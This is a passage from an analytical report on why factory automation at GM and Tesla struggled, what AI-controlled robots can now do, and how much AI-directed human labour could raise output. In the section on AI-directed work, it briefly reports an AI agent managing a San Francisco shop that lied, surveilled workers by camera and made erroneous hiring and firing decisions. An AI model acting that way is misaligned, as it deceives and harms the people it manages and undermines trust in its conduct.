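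Toyota deliberately kept its buffers small despite the risk of stoppages. MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High-Performance Manufacturing*, explain that large buffers let a plant ignore its faults, while small ones make every fault immediately visible, so workers have to find its cause. This works only if the workers can solve the problems. Where they can, stations gradually become more reliable. If each station is 99.99% reliable, a line of 100 runs 99% of the time with no buffers.

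### Variation, late changes and unstable processes

The same arithmetic applies to parts as well as machines. If robots fit 100 parts to each car and 1% of the parts are slightly out of shape or position, about 63% of cars will contain at least one such part. A worker can push a little harder, turn the part round or take another, but a robot without good sensing jams, or forces the part in and sends the car on with the fault.

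Product variety adds to the problem. Robots can in principle let a factory make several models, but GM set up its plants to produce just one or two, according to CNN Money's *GM and me* (2008). Such a plant cannot switch to whichever car is selling. Late design changes are also expensive, because a worker can learn to fit a modified bracket in minutes, while much of a robot's setup works with only one version of the part. Tesla was still changing the Model 3's production process while it tried to increase output, so it incurred this expense repeatedly.

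Automating a process before simplifying it is also a mistake. The bumper system of the 1990 Cadillac Seville, built at Hamtramck, needed 217 fasteners. For the 1992 model, engineers replaced nuts and bolts with snap-in parts and cut the number to 34. If a robot installed each fastener correctly 99.9% of the time, about 20% of the older bumpers would have had a fault, compared with 3% of the newer ones. The redesign would have improved quality more than a much better robot. Tesla's mats are an extreme case, because engineers built a machine for a step the car did not need. Charles McElyea, a factory automation engineer quoted in the Tuck School case, said that a factory needs a prepared workforce to automate successfully.

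### Bad management or limited machines

Most business writers think GM's management was at fault. Their strongest evidence is NUMMI, where the same workers did far better under Toyota. Hamtramck's later history also supports them. By 2001 the plant had more than 1,100 robots, four times as many as when it opened, yet in 1999 it had still needed 43.1 hours to build a car, according to Automotive Design & Production. After GM introduced a new production system built around its workers, the figure fell to 30.4 hours in 2001. Some of that gain may be recovery from a new model launch in 1999.

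The widest evidence comes from MacDuffie and Krafcik, who compared 62 car plants around the world. They separated "lean" plants, with small buffers, teamwork and extensive training, from traditional mass-production plants. They then divided each group by whether machines did more or less than the average of 24% of the steps in welding, painting and assembly.

| Type of plant | Less automated | More automated |
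|---|---|---|
| Mass production | 41 hours per car, 104 defects per 100 cars | 30 hours, 79 defects |
| Lean production | 35 hours, 73 defects | 22 hours, 49 defects |

MacDuffie and Krafcik conclude that a plant needs lean organisation to use high levels of automation effectively, but their averages support a weaker claim. More automated plants needed 11 fewer hours per car under mass production and 13 fewer under lean production, and they had about 25 fewer defects per 100 cars in both cases. Automation was therefore associated with better results even in plants without lean organisation. The lean comparison is uncertain because very few lean plants had little automation, and hours per car leave out the cost of the machines, which was central to GM's problem.

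The other explanation is that the machines could not perceive and adapt well enough. In 1984 a Ford engineer said that robots were still little used in assembly because they had lacked precision, touch and vision, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Robots in an auto lab show off the drill*. Tesla had far better robots and much less of GM's bureaucracy, but it also ran into trouble in assembly. Shortly before Musk's admission, the Bernstein analysts Max Warburton and Toni Sacconaghi argued that robots in final assembly could tighten a bolt consistently but could not detect a crooked thread or a defective seal. Management alone would not explain why automation kept failing in final assembly while succeeding elsewhere in the same plants.

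Limited perception determined which tasks the robots failed at, and managers decided how much to risk on automating those tasks before testing them. Ford and Chrysler had the same technology in the 1980s but avoided GM's chaos, largely because they were short of money and had to automate slowly. Better AI would directly reduce the perception problem, but it would help with the management problem only if managers acted on its assessments of whether a line was ready.

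### Failures that become famous

GM and Tesla are a biased sample. Plants that install robots and meet their targets get little coverage, so famous failures make automation look riskier than it usually is. GM also had successes, such as the automated welding at its plant in Lordstown, Ohio. When the plant opened in 1970, machines did more than 90% of the body welding, compared with 20% to 40% in traditional plants, and the line could build over 100 cars an hour. The plant later became notorious for strikes.

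Welding and painting stayed automated almost everywhere. Harbour and Schmidt reported in *Tomorrow's Factories Will Need Better Processes, Not Just Better Robots* (2018) that paint shops in most mature markets were more than 90% automated. Two-thirds of car workers were in general assembly, where people fit the interior, wiring and trim. Welding robots handle stiff metal panels that fixtures hold in known positions, and paint robots do not have to touch the car. Assembly is harder to automate because it involves flexible cables, soft trim and small connectors in awkward places, and the mix of models can change daily. Robots have slowly become more common in assembly too. According to Assembly Magazine, GM has installed more than 50 collaborative robots at Hamtramck, now called Factory Zero, to attach components to vehicles.

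### Which causes better AI would remove

Many of the problems were in engineering work done at a computer, including faulty software, badly sequenced instructions and monitoring data that nobody could interpret in time. Capable AI should be very good at this work. It could also test whether a design is easy to assemble before anyone orders a machine, which might have kept Tesla from installing its mat robot.

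Physical causes would remain. Tools wear out, and new machines take time to build and deliver however quickly AI designs them. Reliability also takes time to prove. A station that works 99.9% of the time and stops for five minutes on average will stop about once every 83 hours, so seeing ten stops would take about five weeks of continuous running. Simulation can catch many faults earlier, but only if it includes their causes.

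| Cause of failure | Example | Would better AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Programming errors | Wrong body parts at Hamtramck; Tesla's battery-module software | Mostly yes |
| Exceptions, such as a part that does not fit | Soft mats at Tesla; Boeing's unfinished fastening | Largely, if robots also have the touch and dexterity to act |
| Slow diagnosis | Hamtramck's unread monitoring data | Mostly yes |
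| Product variation and late design changes | GM plants built for one or two models | Partly: programs change quickly, but grippers and fixtures still have to be made |
| Automating an unstable or unnecessary process | Cadillac's 217-fastener bumper; Tesla's mats | Partly: AI can find the problem, but managers must act on it |
| Worn or broken parts | Breakdowns of Hamtramck's guided vehicles | No: AI can predict wear and schedule repairs, but not prevent all stops |
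| Lead times for new equipment | Tesla's replacement module line from Germany | No: AI shortens the design stage, but building and shipping remain |
| Unproven equipment | Hamtramck's launch; Boeing's paired robots | No: simulation helps, but reliability takes running time to establish |
| Too little demand for one product | NeXT; the Speedfactories | No, though more flexible machines would reduce the loss |

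## Which manual tasks AI-controlled robots can do

The robots at Hamtramck and Fremont repeated motions that engineers had programmed in advance, so a part slightly out of position could stop them. Robotics companies increasingly use neural networks that turn camera images directly into movement, which lets a robot change its grip when a towel lands in an unexpected shape. How much manual work these robots can take over depends partly on this software and partly on whether their hands and sensors are good enough, and experts disagree about both.

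### How learned control works

Many of the new systems split the job between a slow model and a fast one, because a model large enough to understand "put the fragile things on the top shelf" runs too slowly to catch a slipping cup. One example is *Helix*, the control system from the American humanoid robot company Figure. Its slow model interprets the scene and the instruction and works out what the robot should do next. It passes the result to a smaller network, called a policy, which uses it, along with the current sensor readings, to update the robot's movements 200 times a second.

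The newer policy presented in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* controls the whole body, from the legs to individual fingers, using touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the head and palms. Beneath it, Figure added a whole-body controller that it trained entirely in simulation. The training used more than 200,000 parallel environments, with conditions varied between them so that the controller would also work on real robots.

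Developers usually start with a general model trained on varied data, such as images, text, video or recordings of robots. They then adapt it with examples of the job they want done, rather than training a network from scratch for each task. *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI by Rivière and Denain (2026), found that every leading company attempting the hardest tasks works this way. It cites a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, with 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, in which an adapted general model matched or beat single-task models on nearly every task.

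### Training data and the 100,000-year gap

The most useful training examples come from teleoperation, where a person controls a robot remotely. An operator might use the robot to fold a towel hundreds of times while a computer records the camera images and the exact position of every joint. A network learns to imitate these recordings, but each minute of data takes at least a minute of a person's time.

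Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines, estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data for a large vision-language model. By comparison, the largest teleoperated dataset at the time held about one year of robot activity and had taken most of a year to collect.

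Simulation can supply unlimited training data, and it works well for walking and flying. It is unreliable for handling objects, because whether a grip holds depends on friction and tiny deformations that simulators model badly. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Video of people at work is also plentiful, and YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of footage of all kinds. But video contains no motor commands, and software cannot yet recover the precise three-dimensional path of a hand from flat images.

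Goldberg accepts that enough data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. He thinks the quickest route is to use conventional engineering to make robots reliable at narrow jobs, put them to work, and save the data they generate. Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. Other roboticists put more weight on data. Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for data-driven methods in a debate that Goldberg moderated, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*.

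The 100,000-year figure is extrapolated from one year's collection rate, so it would shrink quickly if collection grew. If robots gathered one year of data in the first year and the amount gathered doubled annually, the total would pass 100,000 years of data in the seventeenth year. With tenfold annual growth, it would do so in the sixth. Nobody has shown that robots need as much data as language models.

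Teleoperation data is still growing slowly. A training centre that opened in Cixi, China, in May 2026 has 40 robots and expects to provide more than 90 hours of effective training a day, which is less than four years' worth each year (Xinhua, 2026, *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor*). Figure is relying on video instead, and plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores (Koetsier, 2026, *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*). Its dataset, Index, grows by about 35 minutes of recording every second, or about 2,100 years of material a year (腾讯科技, *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*). At that pace, it would reach 100,000 years in under five decades. But the recordings show people, so they are useful only if skills transfer from human bodies to robot ones.

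### The work a self-copying economy needs

In July 2026 Binder estimated which manual tasks matter for an industrial explosion. He started from US input-output tables, which are official accounts of what each industry buys from every other, and replaced the human labour in them with the chips and robots that could do the same work. He found that an economy that uses its output to expand itself would consist mostly of construction, machinery, electrical equipment, computers and other heavy industry. It would need very little of the work that waiters, teachers, lawyers and doctors do, so the difficulty of automating their jobs would have little effect on how fast it could grow.

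Binder then took the occupations this economy would still need and split each into activities using O*NET, a US government database of what workers in each occupation do. He weighted each activity by the number of people who perform it and sorted the activities by what a machine would need to take them over.

| What the work requires | Share of the labour |
|---|---|
| No body: remote work, or tasks that are no longer needed | More than half |
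| Operating a machine such as a car or crane | 6% |
| Perceiving, such as reading a gauge or measuring a part | 8% |
| Moving about and using hands | 33% |

The remote work is mostly routine record-keeping and coordination. An AI system could operate a crane if engineers fitted the crane with sensors and electronic controls, and fixed instruments or a small drone could do most of the perceiving. The remaining 33% of the labour this economy needs is about half factory work, 32% outdoor field work such as construction, and 18% maintenance and repair. Maintenance and repair are therefore about 6% of the total.

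These shares depend on Binder's judgement of what each activity requires, and another analyst might sort the activities differently. The method also counts activities rather than hours. A pipefitter might use tools in only three of ten listed activities but spend most of the day on those three. Many activities also happen together, as when a mechanic judges a part's fit while pushing it into place. Both problems probably make the manual share look too small. Binder did not grade construction tasks individually, but he thinks they look feasible because the pieces are large and machines already supply most of the force.

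The share of work that machines can't do limits how much a fixed workforce could produce. If machines did everything except the 33%, and people moved freely into the remaining work, the same number of workers could support about three times the output. If machines did everything except the 6%, those workers could support about 17 times the output.

### Why today's bodies may be good enough

Binder argues that the machines needed for most of this work already exist or would take only ordinary engineering to build. His best evidence is teleoperation. If a person can do a job through a robot, the robot's body is good enough and only the controller is missing. In a Wall Street Journal demonstration, a remote operator in a virtual-reality headset used NEO, 1X's home humanoid, to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry.

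The operator was slow and clumsy, but a headset conveys little about weight or grip, so such demonstrations show the minimum a robot's body can do. They also involve light work, and Binder found no humanoids digging or using power tools. Since industrial arms can already lift as much as 2,300 kg, he thinks this reflects the market for home robots, where safety matters more than strength.

He also points to people who work with a split-hook prosthesis in place of a hand. The hook has two rigid fingers, which the wearer opens by pulling a cable with the shoulder. Wearers farm, weld and do construction work with almost no sense of touch in the hook. The comparison slightly overstates what robots can do, because the wearer can feel the tension in the cable and has a lifetime of experience with objects. Still, it shows that intelligence can make up for a crude gripper in a wide range of jobs.

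Factories can often avoid the need for hands. Engineers can mount a screwdriver on a robot's arm so that the robot doesn't have to grip it. Automatic screwdriving stations already detect a crossed thread from the twisting force. Designers can add pins that guide parts into alignment and use connectors that a simple gripper can join.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, takes this idea further in *Toward deep automation*. He argues that humanoids are too expensive, clumsy and slow for mass production. If a product needs 1,000 motions, a factory could buy 1,000 general-purpose robots or pass the product along a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each make one motion. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times faster, the chain produces 1,000 times as much for the same money.

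Such a chain makes only one product, and that limitation ruined Adidas's Speedfactories. Drexler's answer is to have AI design new chains cheaply. Computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers can already make unusual parts with little labour once they have detailed instructions. Adaptable robots would still be useful for assembling the chains, but that work is infrequent and people could do it. His argument applies well to the factory half of Binder's manual work, less well to construction sites, and very little to repairing a pump in a basement.

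### The argument from touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and sold thousands of humanoid robots to factories, thinks robots will fail to learn dexterity from video. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he notes that speech recognition, image labelling and language models, whose success robot makers hope to repeat, all learned from huge datasets. But engineers first processed that data in ways that suited human hearing, vision or writing. They could do this because people had spent decades or centuries learning how to record sound, images and language and send them over long distances. No comparable technology exists for touch, so nobody knows how to record what a skilled hand feels.

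The hairless skin of the human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

Brooks also quotes Benjie Holson, a colleague at the warehouse-robot company Robust.AI, on the limits of training robots by demonstration. The operator gets no force feedback from the robot's wrists, has little control over individual fingers, and can't feel what the robot touches. Holson estimates the resulting precision at one to three centimetres, which is enough for folding towels but not for fitting a small connector. Brooks calls the idea that humanoids will match people at manual work within decades "pure fantasy thinking", and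 he expects the first profitable use of even minimally dexterous humanoids to be more than ten years away. He has long argued that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to become solid laboratory demonstrations.

The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman did light the match. It suggests that losing fingertip touch makes a delicate job much slower, not impossible, and she could still feel the forces in the rest of her hand. Brooks is also mainly criticizing the plan to put humanoids into existing jobs without changing the workplace. Binder's and Drexler's arguments do not depend on that plan, since both would redesign much of the work.

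In 2025, Holson set out 15 tests that he thought robots could not yet pass, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Within a few months, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them using only cameras and simple grippers. Rivière and Denain put the average success rate at about 52%, and the robot that unlocked a door with a key took about five times as long as a person. Robots that learn without touch can therefore do more than Brooks expected, but they are not yet reliable enough for a factory. Holson has since published a harder set of tests, which no robot had completed by July 2026.

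### Whether tacit skill is a separate obstacle

Skilled workers know many things they can't put into words, such as how a bolt feels just before its thread strips. A common objection to rapid automation is that AI trained on text will lack this tacit knowledge. Binder replies that office work also requires a lot of tacit knowledge, so an AI that could do every remote job would already have to be good at acquiring it.

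Learning from demonstration is a more direct answer, because no one has to explain the skill. An operator who tugs the corner of a towel to check whether it lies flat passes on that trick by doing it. Many hand skills also consist of movements that last a second or two, so robots could practise them a huge number of times. Once one robot has learned a skill, a company can copy it to all its other robots, whereas each human apprentice has to learn it from scratch.

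Some tacit skill depends on feel, and for that skill the objection is the same as Brooks's argument about sensors. Other tacit skill is specific to one place, such as knowing which valve in an old plant sticks in cold weather. A robot would have to learn this from the plant's staff or records, or by working there. Neither kind looks like a separate barrier, because tacit skill mostly requires the right sensors and enough practice.

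### Cables, blind work and cramped repairs

Flexible materials are difficult for robots to handle because they change shape when touched. Workers still assemble most wiring harnesses, the bundles of cable inside cars and appliances, by hand. Machines can cut, strip and crimp the wires, but none can lay out a whole harness. Laboratory robots are only starting to press single wires into clamps.

Plugging in a cable is easier for robots than laying it out. Rivière and Denain report that a robot inserted four kinds of rigid connector every time, though it took 27 seconds for each one. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. That result is impressive, but the battery packs are open and well lit. No robot has tried to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer, where space is tight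 and the robot's own hand blocks its cameras.

Tasks done entirely by feel are probably the hardest for robots. A mechanic can reach behind a flange and seat a connector without seeing it, while most robot grippers sense almost nothing at the point of contact. Repair combines such tasks with cramped spaces, old equipment, and breakdowns that differ every time. A capable AI should be good at diagnosing the fault, but the robot must also fit into the space to reach it.

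Better design could remove much of this work. Technicians already swap whole modules in aircraft and data centres and repair the faulty ones on a bench, where a robot can see and reach everything. But equipment designed this way has to replace what is already installed, which takes years for a power station or refinery. Binder guesses that today's robots could not do a few percent of tasks even with AGI controlling them, and could do a larger share only awkwardly. He expects designers to improve the robots while factories are building them, so he does not think missing designs would delay growth much. This seems reasonable for new factories but less convincing for the mines, grids and chemical plants that would have to supply them in the early years.

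### Robots in 30 unfamiliar homes

The clearest recent test of whether robots can work in unfamiliar homes came from Figure in September 2026. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. It had trained them on all three tasks elsewhere, but collected no data in these homes and left the test objects out of its task training. Tidying meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys. An attempt at any task failed if the robot only partly finished it or if a person intervened for safety.

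The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A version with the same task training but without Index, Figure's video dataset, succeeded in only 9%. This is good evidence that skills can transfer from people to robots, which Goldberg and Brooks had doubted. The gap probably overstates the value of Index, though, because the weaker version started from random settings, while Figure's previous model started from a general vision-language model, as most competitors' models do. With half as much task data, the new model matched the success rate that the previous one had reached in a single home where it had trained.

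In Figure's videos, tidying a room took about a minute and a half and folding four towels took more than five minutes, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Figure designed and ran the test itself, and 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that some competitors deny its model generalises at all. Even if Figure's results are accurate, a robot that fails 44% of the time would have to cut its failures 44-fold to reach 99% reliability.

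Homes are harder for robots than factories in one respect, because nobody can arrange them to suit the robot. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes doing a simple task in a new setting as a bigger challenge than feats of dexterity. Factory robots need much less ability to handle new settings and much more reliability. Figure's test is therefore most relevant to construction and repair, where every site is different, although none of its three tasks needed force or tools.

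### Factory and warehouse pilots

BMW ran the best-documented factory trial of a humanoid robot. Over ten months in 2025, Figure 02 picked up sheet-metal parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and positioned them for welding. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. That is about one part every 50 seconds and 29 hours a week, less than one full-time job. BMW also had to add safety barriers and improve the plant's wireless network.

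BMW considered the trial successful enough to continue. The newer Figure 03 sorts parts into carts in the order the assembly line needs them (Сергеев, *На заводе BMW трудоустроили человекоподобных роботов*, 2026), and the company is also testing humanoids in Leipzig (eWeek, *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI*, 2026). But in August 2026, people in car plants were still faster than humanoids (Carscoops, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, 2026). Experts quoted in The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) doubted that the robots would deliver the promised efficiency gains.

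Chinese trials have produced better results on narrower jobs. Xinhua reports that a robot called G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics factory without an error. This is strong evidence of reliability on that task, although the true error rate could still be about one in 800. A G2 on a line making seat-belt parts cut the time to tap a hole from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. Aitu, which makes sewing robots, says its machines separate layers of fabric correctly 97% of the time, but only for one type of product and one fabric. Its general manager, Lou Lingtong, said that humanoids are "still unable to run an entire production flow without human involvement".

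Companies supplied nearly all of these figures and had a strong incentive to choose their best shifts. Each trial also covers only one workstation. In November 2026 the logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik announced plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years. The rollout depends on trials that start in 2027 and must meet agreed targets for safety and productivity, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

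### Paid work and human supervision

Robots with learned control are already in paid use in a few places, and most of them are not humanoid. Rivière and Denain give examples, and also describe a package-sorting demonstration by Figure that had not led to paid use when they wrote in February 2026.

| Robot and task | Stage | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure humanoid sorting packages for an hour | Demonstration | 95% | About four times slower than a person |
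| DYNA arms folding towels for ten commercial clients | Paid work | 99% accepted | About 60% of human speed, measured on napkins |
| Amazon's Vulcan arm picking and stowing goods | Working in warehouses | Over 99% | Close to human speed |
| Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloading boxes | Sold commercially | Over 99% | Apparently faster than people |

The success rates for Vulcan and Stretch are estimates from interviews with roboticists. Both robots do simple jobs in places that warehouse operators arranged for them, and DYNA's clients send uniform towels and napkins. A robot that is slower than a person can still do more work in a day because it doesn't need to sleep. At half a person's speed, a robot working 20 hours a day does more than a person does in an eight-hour shift.

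People still help these robots in almost every case. A worker has to drive Stretch to the next container, and Vulcan alerts a worker when it can't handle an item. Owners of NEO, 1X's $20,000 home robot, can book a remote expert to supervise tasks it hasn't learned, so a person does some of the work. Ambi's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps each time. At three drops an hour and one minute per fix, one person could look after at most 20 machines.

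## Human workers directed by AI

Most robots now in paid work need human help. Having AI direct human workers requires no new robots. Forethought treats this as the first stage of an industrial explosion and estimates that it could multiply physical output by about ten. Trials and factory data suggest a smaller multiple, probably between 1.6 and 4.5.

### Measuring, advising and coordinating

An AI system would use workers' phones or glasses to record how long each step takes, which parts run short and which mistakes recur. Guiding someone through an assembly or a repair is harder than recording this. According to *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of research on smart glasses, the device has to recognise the current step, the relevant part or tool, the steps already completed and what the worker may do next.

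AI systems would advise workers during the task. They would warn a worker who was about to press in a seal upside down, and a new recruit could repair a pump while the AI diagnosed the fault from video. With records from a whole factory, AI could also redesign the process, as FANUC's engineers did when they changed the layout of their sheet-metal plant.

AI systems would also coordinate work across sites. If a transformer plant fell a week behind, an AI system could reassign the crew due to install the transformer, rebook the crane, and change the order in which the plant finished its remaining units. Schedulers, foremen and buyers do this today by phone and email, often with incomplete information.

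A crude version of AI-directed work already exists in retail. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run small businesses, has put agents in charge of a shop and a café. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). The San Francisco shop's agent, Luna, hired two full-time workers. It also watched staff by camera, lied, and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan, according to OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026). It later fired an employee for repeated lateness, and the shop lost a lot of money, according to OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026). These failures come from only one shop, and they involve judgement about people and money more than instructions for physical work.

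### Where the tenfold estimate comes from

Forethought's estimate has three factors.

| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | About 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | Office workers could move to physical work once AI does their jobs |

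The factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10.

The worker figure comes from studies of mostly manual jobs. Assuming that output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 times the average in one study and 1.9 times in another. To achieve these gains, AI would have to raise the average worker to a level that only about one in 740 reaches. Davidson and Hadshar think AI might also push people beyond today's best. For firms, they use two standard deviations because AI could not quickly replace old equipment. At that level, the studies they cite give gains of 1.7 to 3.7 times.

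Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent, but they overlap. A well-run firm is productive partly because it trains its workers well, so multiplying the first two factors counts some of the same gain twice. Former office workers would start as beginners and lower average productivity. Doubling the number of workers would also not double output from the same machines, unless the newcomers worked when the machines now stand idle.

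### Trials of AI guidance

The largest gains come from small trials in which people did unfamiliar tasks. In *Snap, Segment, Deploy* (2025), nine people took an average of 542 seconds to assemble equipment unaided and 219 seconds with a wearable assistant. Practice explains part of the difference if they did the unaided round first. *TanCRAFT* (2026) tested a system that warns people before a likely mistake. People who got these warnings made 0.9 mistakes on average, compared with 4.9 without feedback, and the success rate rose from 45% to 70%. Warnings that came only after a mistake helped less.

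Guidance helps experienced workers less. *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026) compared augmented-reality instructions with a paper manual during a simulated operation. Participants were faster overall with augmented reality, but it helped mainly those who had used the instruments in fewer than four real operations. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (Delphin, Soraruf and colleagues, November 2026) found no difference in completion time or failed stages between people who assembled a pneumatic piston with full, partial or no guidance. With only eight participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

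A much larger and longer trial also had disappointing results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 beginners eight weeks to learn a set of laboratory procedures. Half could use the internet and the leading AI chatbots of mid-2025, and the other half could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core procedures, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though the AI group tended to get further through the steps. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that text is a poor way to teach hand skills. Today's models are much stronger, and a system that watched the work live might do better than a chatbot that only answers questions.

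Constant direction may slow skilled workers down. In a randomized trial with sales staff, *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence Feedback for Worker Productivity* found that an AI supervisor raised the output of the weakest performers and lowered that of the strongest. Selling is not manual work, but the result suggests that skilled workers should be able to turn the advice off.

Experienced workers doing familiar jobs do most manual work, and none of these trials shows a large gain for them. A doubling of the average worker's productivity therefore looks too optimistic. For comparison, reading glasses raised the productivity of sewing-machine operators by 6% in a randomized trial in India, according to IMPO's *Pairs of Glasses Are Boosting Productivity in Some Garment Factories*. Guidance may matter more for helping people change jobs quickly, which supports the third factor more than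 the first.

### How much better firms could be run

Binder estimates from US plant data that better management by AI could raise the average plant's output by roughly 15%, far less than Forethought's threefold gain. He finds that in a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. He estimates that AI could close about a third of that gap, the part that economists trace to management, research, information technology and workers' education. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement errors.

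The disagreement is partly about the target, because a firm two standard deviations above the mean is well beyond the 90th percentile. But in Binder's data, a plant that far above the middle would be only about 1.9 times as productive as the typical one, which is close to the bottom of Forethought's range.

The best experimental evidence comes from *Does Management Matter?* (2013), in which Bloom, Eifert and colleagues randomly chose Indian textile plants to receive free management consulting. Consultants diagnosed problems in every plant but helped only the treatment plants fix them. Productivity in those plants rose by 17% in the first year. Defects fell by about a third, inventory by about a sixth, and annual profit rose by about $325,000 per plant, according to the Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues such trials. Plants that received only the diagnosis rarely took up the more complex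 practices, such as daily quality meetings. Plants might likewise not adopt such practices if an AI adviser only told them what was wrong.

Some of the gain lasted. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) found that by 2017 the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they still performed better than the control plants. Good practices had also spread to the same firms' other factories.

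The 17% is close to Binder's figure, but Indian textile plants probably had more room to improve than American ones. On the other hand, a few months of consulting is a weak substitute for a permanent AI manager. Bloom and his colleagues concluded that limits on managers' time had stopped good firms from expanding and driving out bad ones. AI could remove that limit by running many more plants well, which would shift production towards the best firms as well as improving the rest.

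Incentives can also affect whether a new tool raises productivity. *Organizational Incentives and the Returns to Technology Adoption* reports a randomized trial of a tool that let workers in Indian garment factories send anonymous messages to management. The tool alone had no effect, but productivity rose by 5% when the factories also paid personnel managers to communicate well with workers.

### What happened when factories adopted AI

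*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI in real factories, found that productivity fell at first. The study, done with the US Census Bureau, used a 2021 survey of about 28,500 plants and records of about 55,000 manufacturing firms. The AI included machine vision, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting, and only about 23% of plants used any.

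After allowing for size, industry, equipment and management, a plant whose AI use was one standard deviation above average was 1.3% less productive. Among the firms, the same difference in AI use was associated with a fall in productivity of about 1.9% between 2012 and 2017. Heavier users held more half-finished stock, bought more robots and cut jobs, which suggests they were reorganising production. The losses were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old. NUMMI had succeeded by sharing targets and performance figures with shop-floor workers, but many of these older plants had stopped doing so. The loss of such practices explains roughly half of the older plants' decline.

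The study also estimates a much larger productivity loss, 44%, for plants on the margin of adopting AI, which make up about 3% of the sample. This figure deserves little weight because it comes from comparing plants whose managers did and did not report a lack of AI expertise. Plants without this lack used only slightly more AI, about 0.08 standard deviations, and had about 6% lower labour productivity. The method attributes the whole gap to AI and scales it up about twelvefold to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation of AI use, so any part of the gap that has another cause is scaled up by the same amount.

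McElheran and her colleagues argue that they found a J-curve, the economists' term for a dip followed by a recovery. Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years, with employment up by an extra 0.8% and labour productivity by an extra 0.3% for each standard deviation of AI use. The productivity gain is far smaller than the earlier loss of 1.9%, though the two figures use different measures of productivity. On average, the recovery had begun by 2021 but was probably incomplete. The growth figures also leave out firms that closed, and the data do not show when each firm adopted AI, so nobody can tell how long the dip lasted.

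All of this predates generative AI, and none of it involved AI directing people step by step. Capable AI could plan the changeover better and might avoid some of the losses. But it would also prompt firms to change much more at once, and older plants would still have to replace routines that work.

### A rough total, and what limits it

These findings suggest lower values for all three factors. The ranges below are judgements, since no trial has measured the combined effect.

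| Source of the gain | Forethought | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Combined | 12 | 1.6 | 4.5 |

For firms, the cautious value assumes that the average plant closes a third of its gap with the 90th percentile, and the generous value assumes that it closes the whole gap. For manual workers, the cautious value assumes that a third of people do office work and half of them switch to manual work. The generous value is consistent with Binder's finding that more than half of the labour in a self-expanding economy is not physical, so moving all of those people would at least double the physical workforce. Neither column allows for AI that runs factories far better than the best existing practice. A tenfold gain would require this, and data on today's plants cannot rule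 it out.

Equipment is probably the tightest limit. Many factories could add night shifts, but steelworks, refineries and chip plants already run around the clock, so more workers there would add little output. Materials are the next limit. Reducing defects would make each tonne of steel go further, but suppliers would still have to expand. Training takes time even with good instructions, as the laboratory trial showed. Guidance systems must also cope with noise, gloves, dust, lost connections and out-of-date procedures, according to *From Seeing to Acting*.

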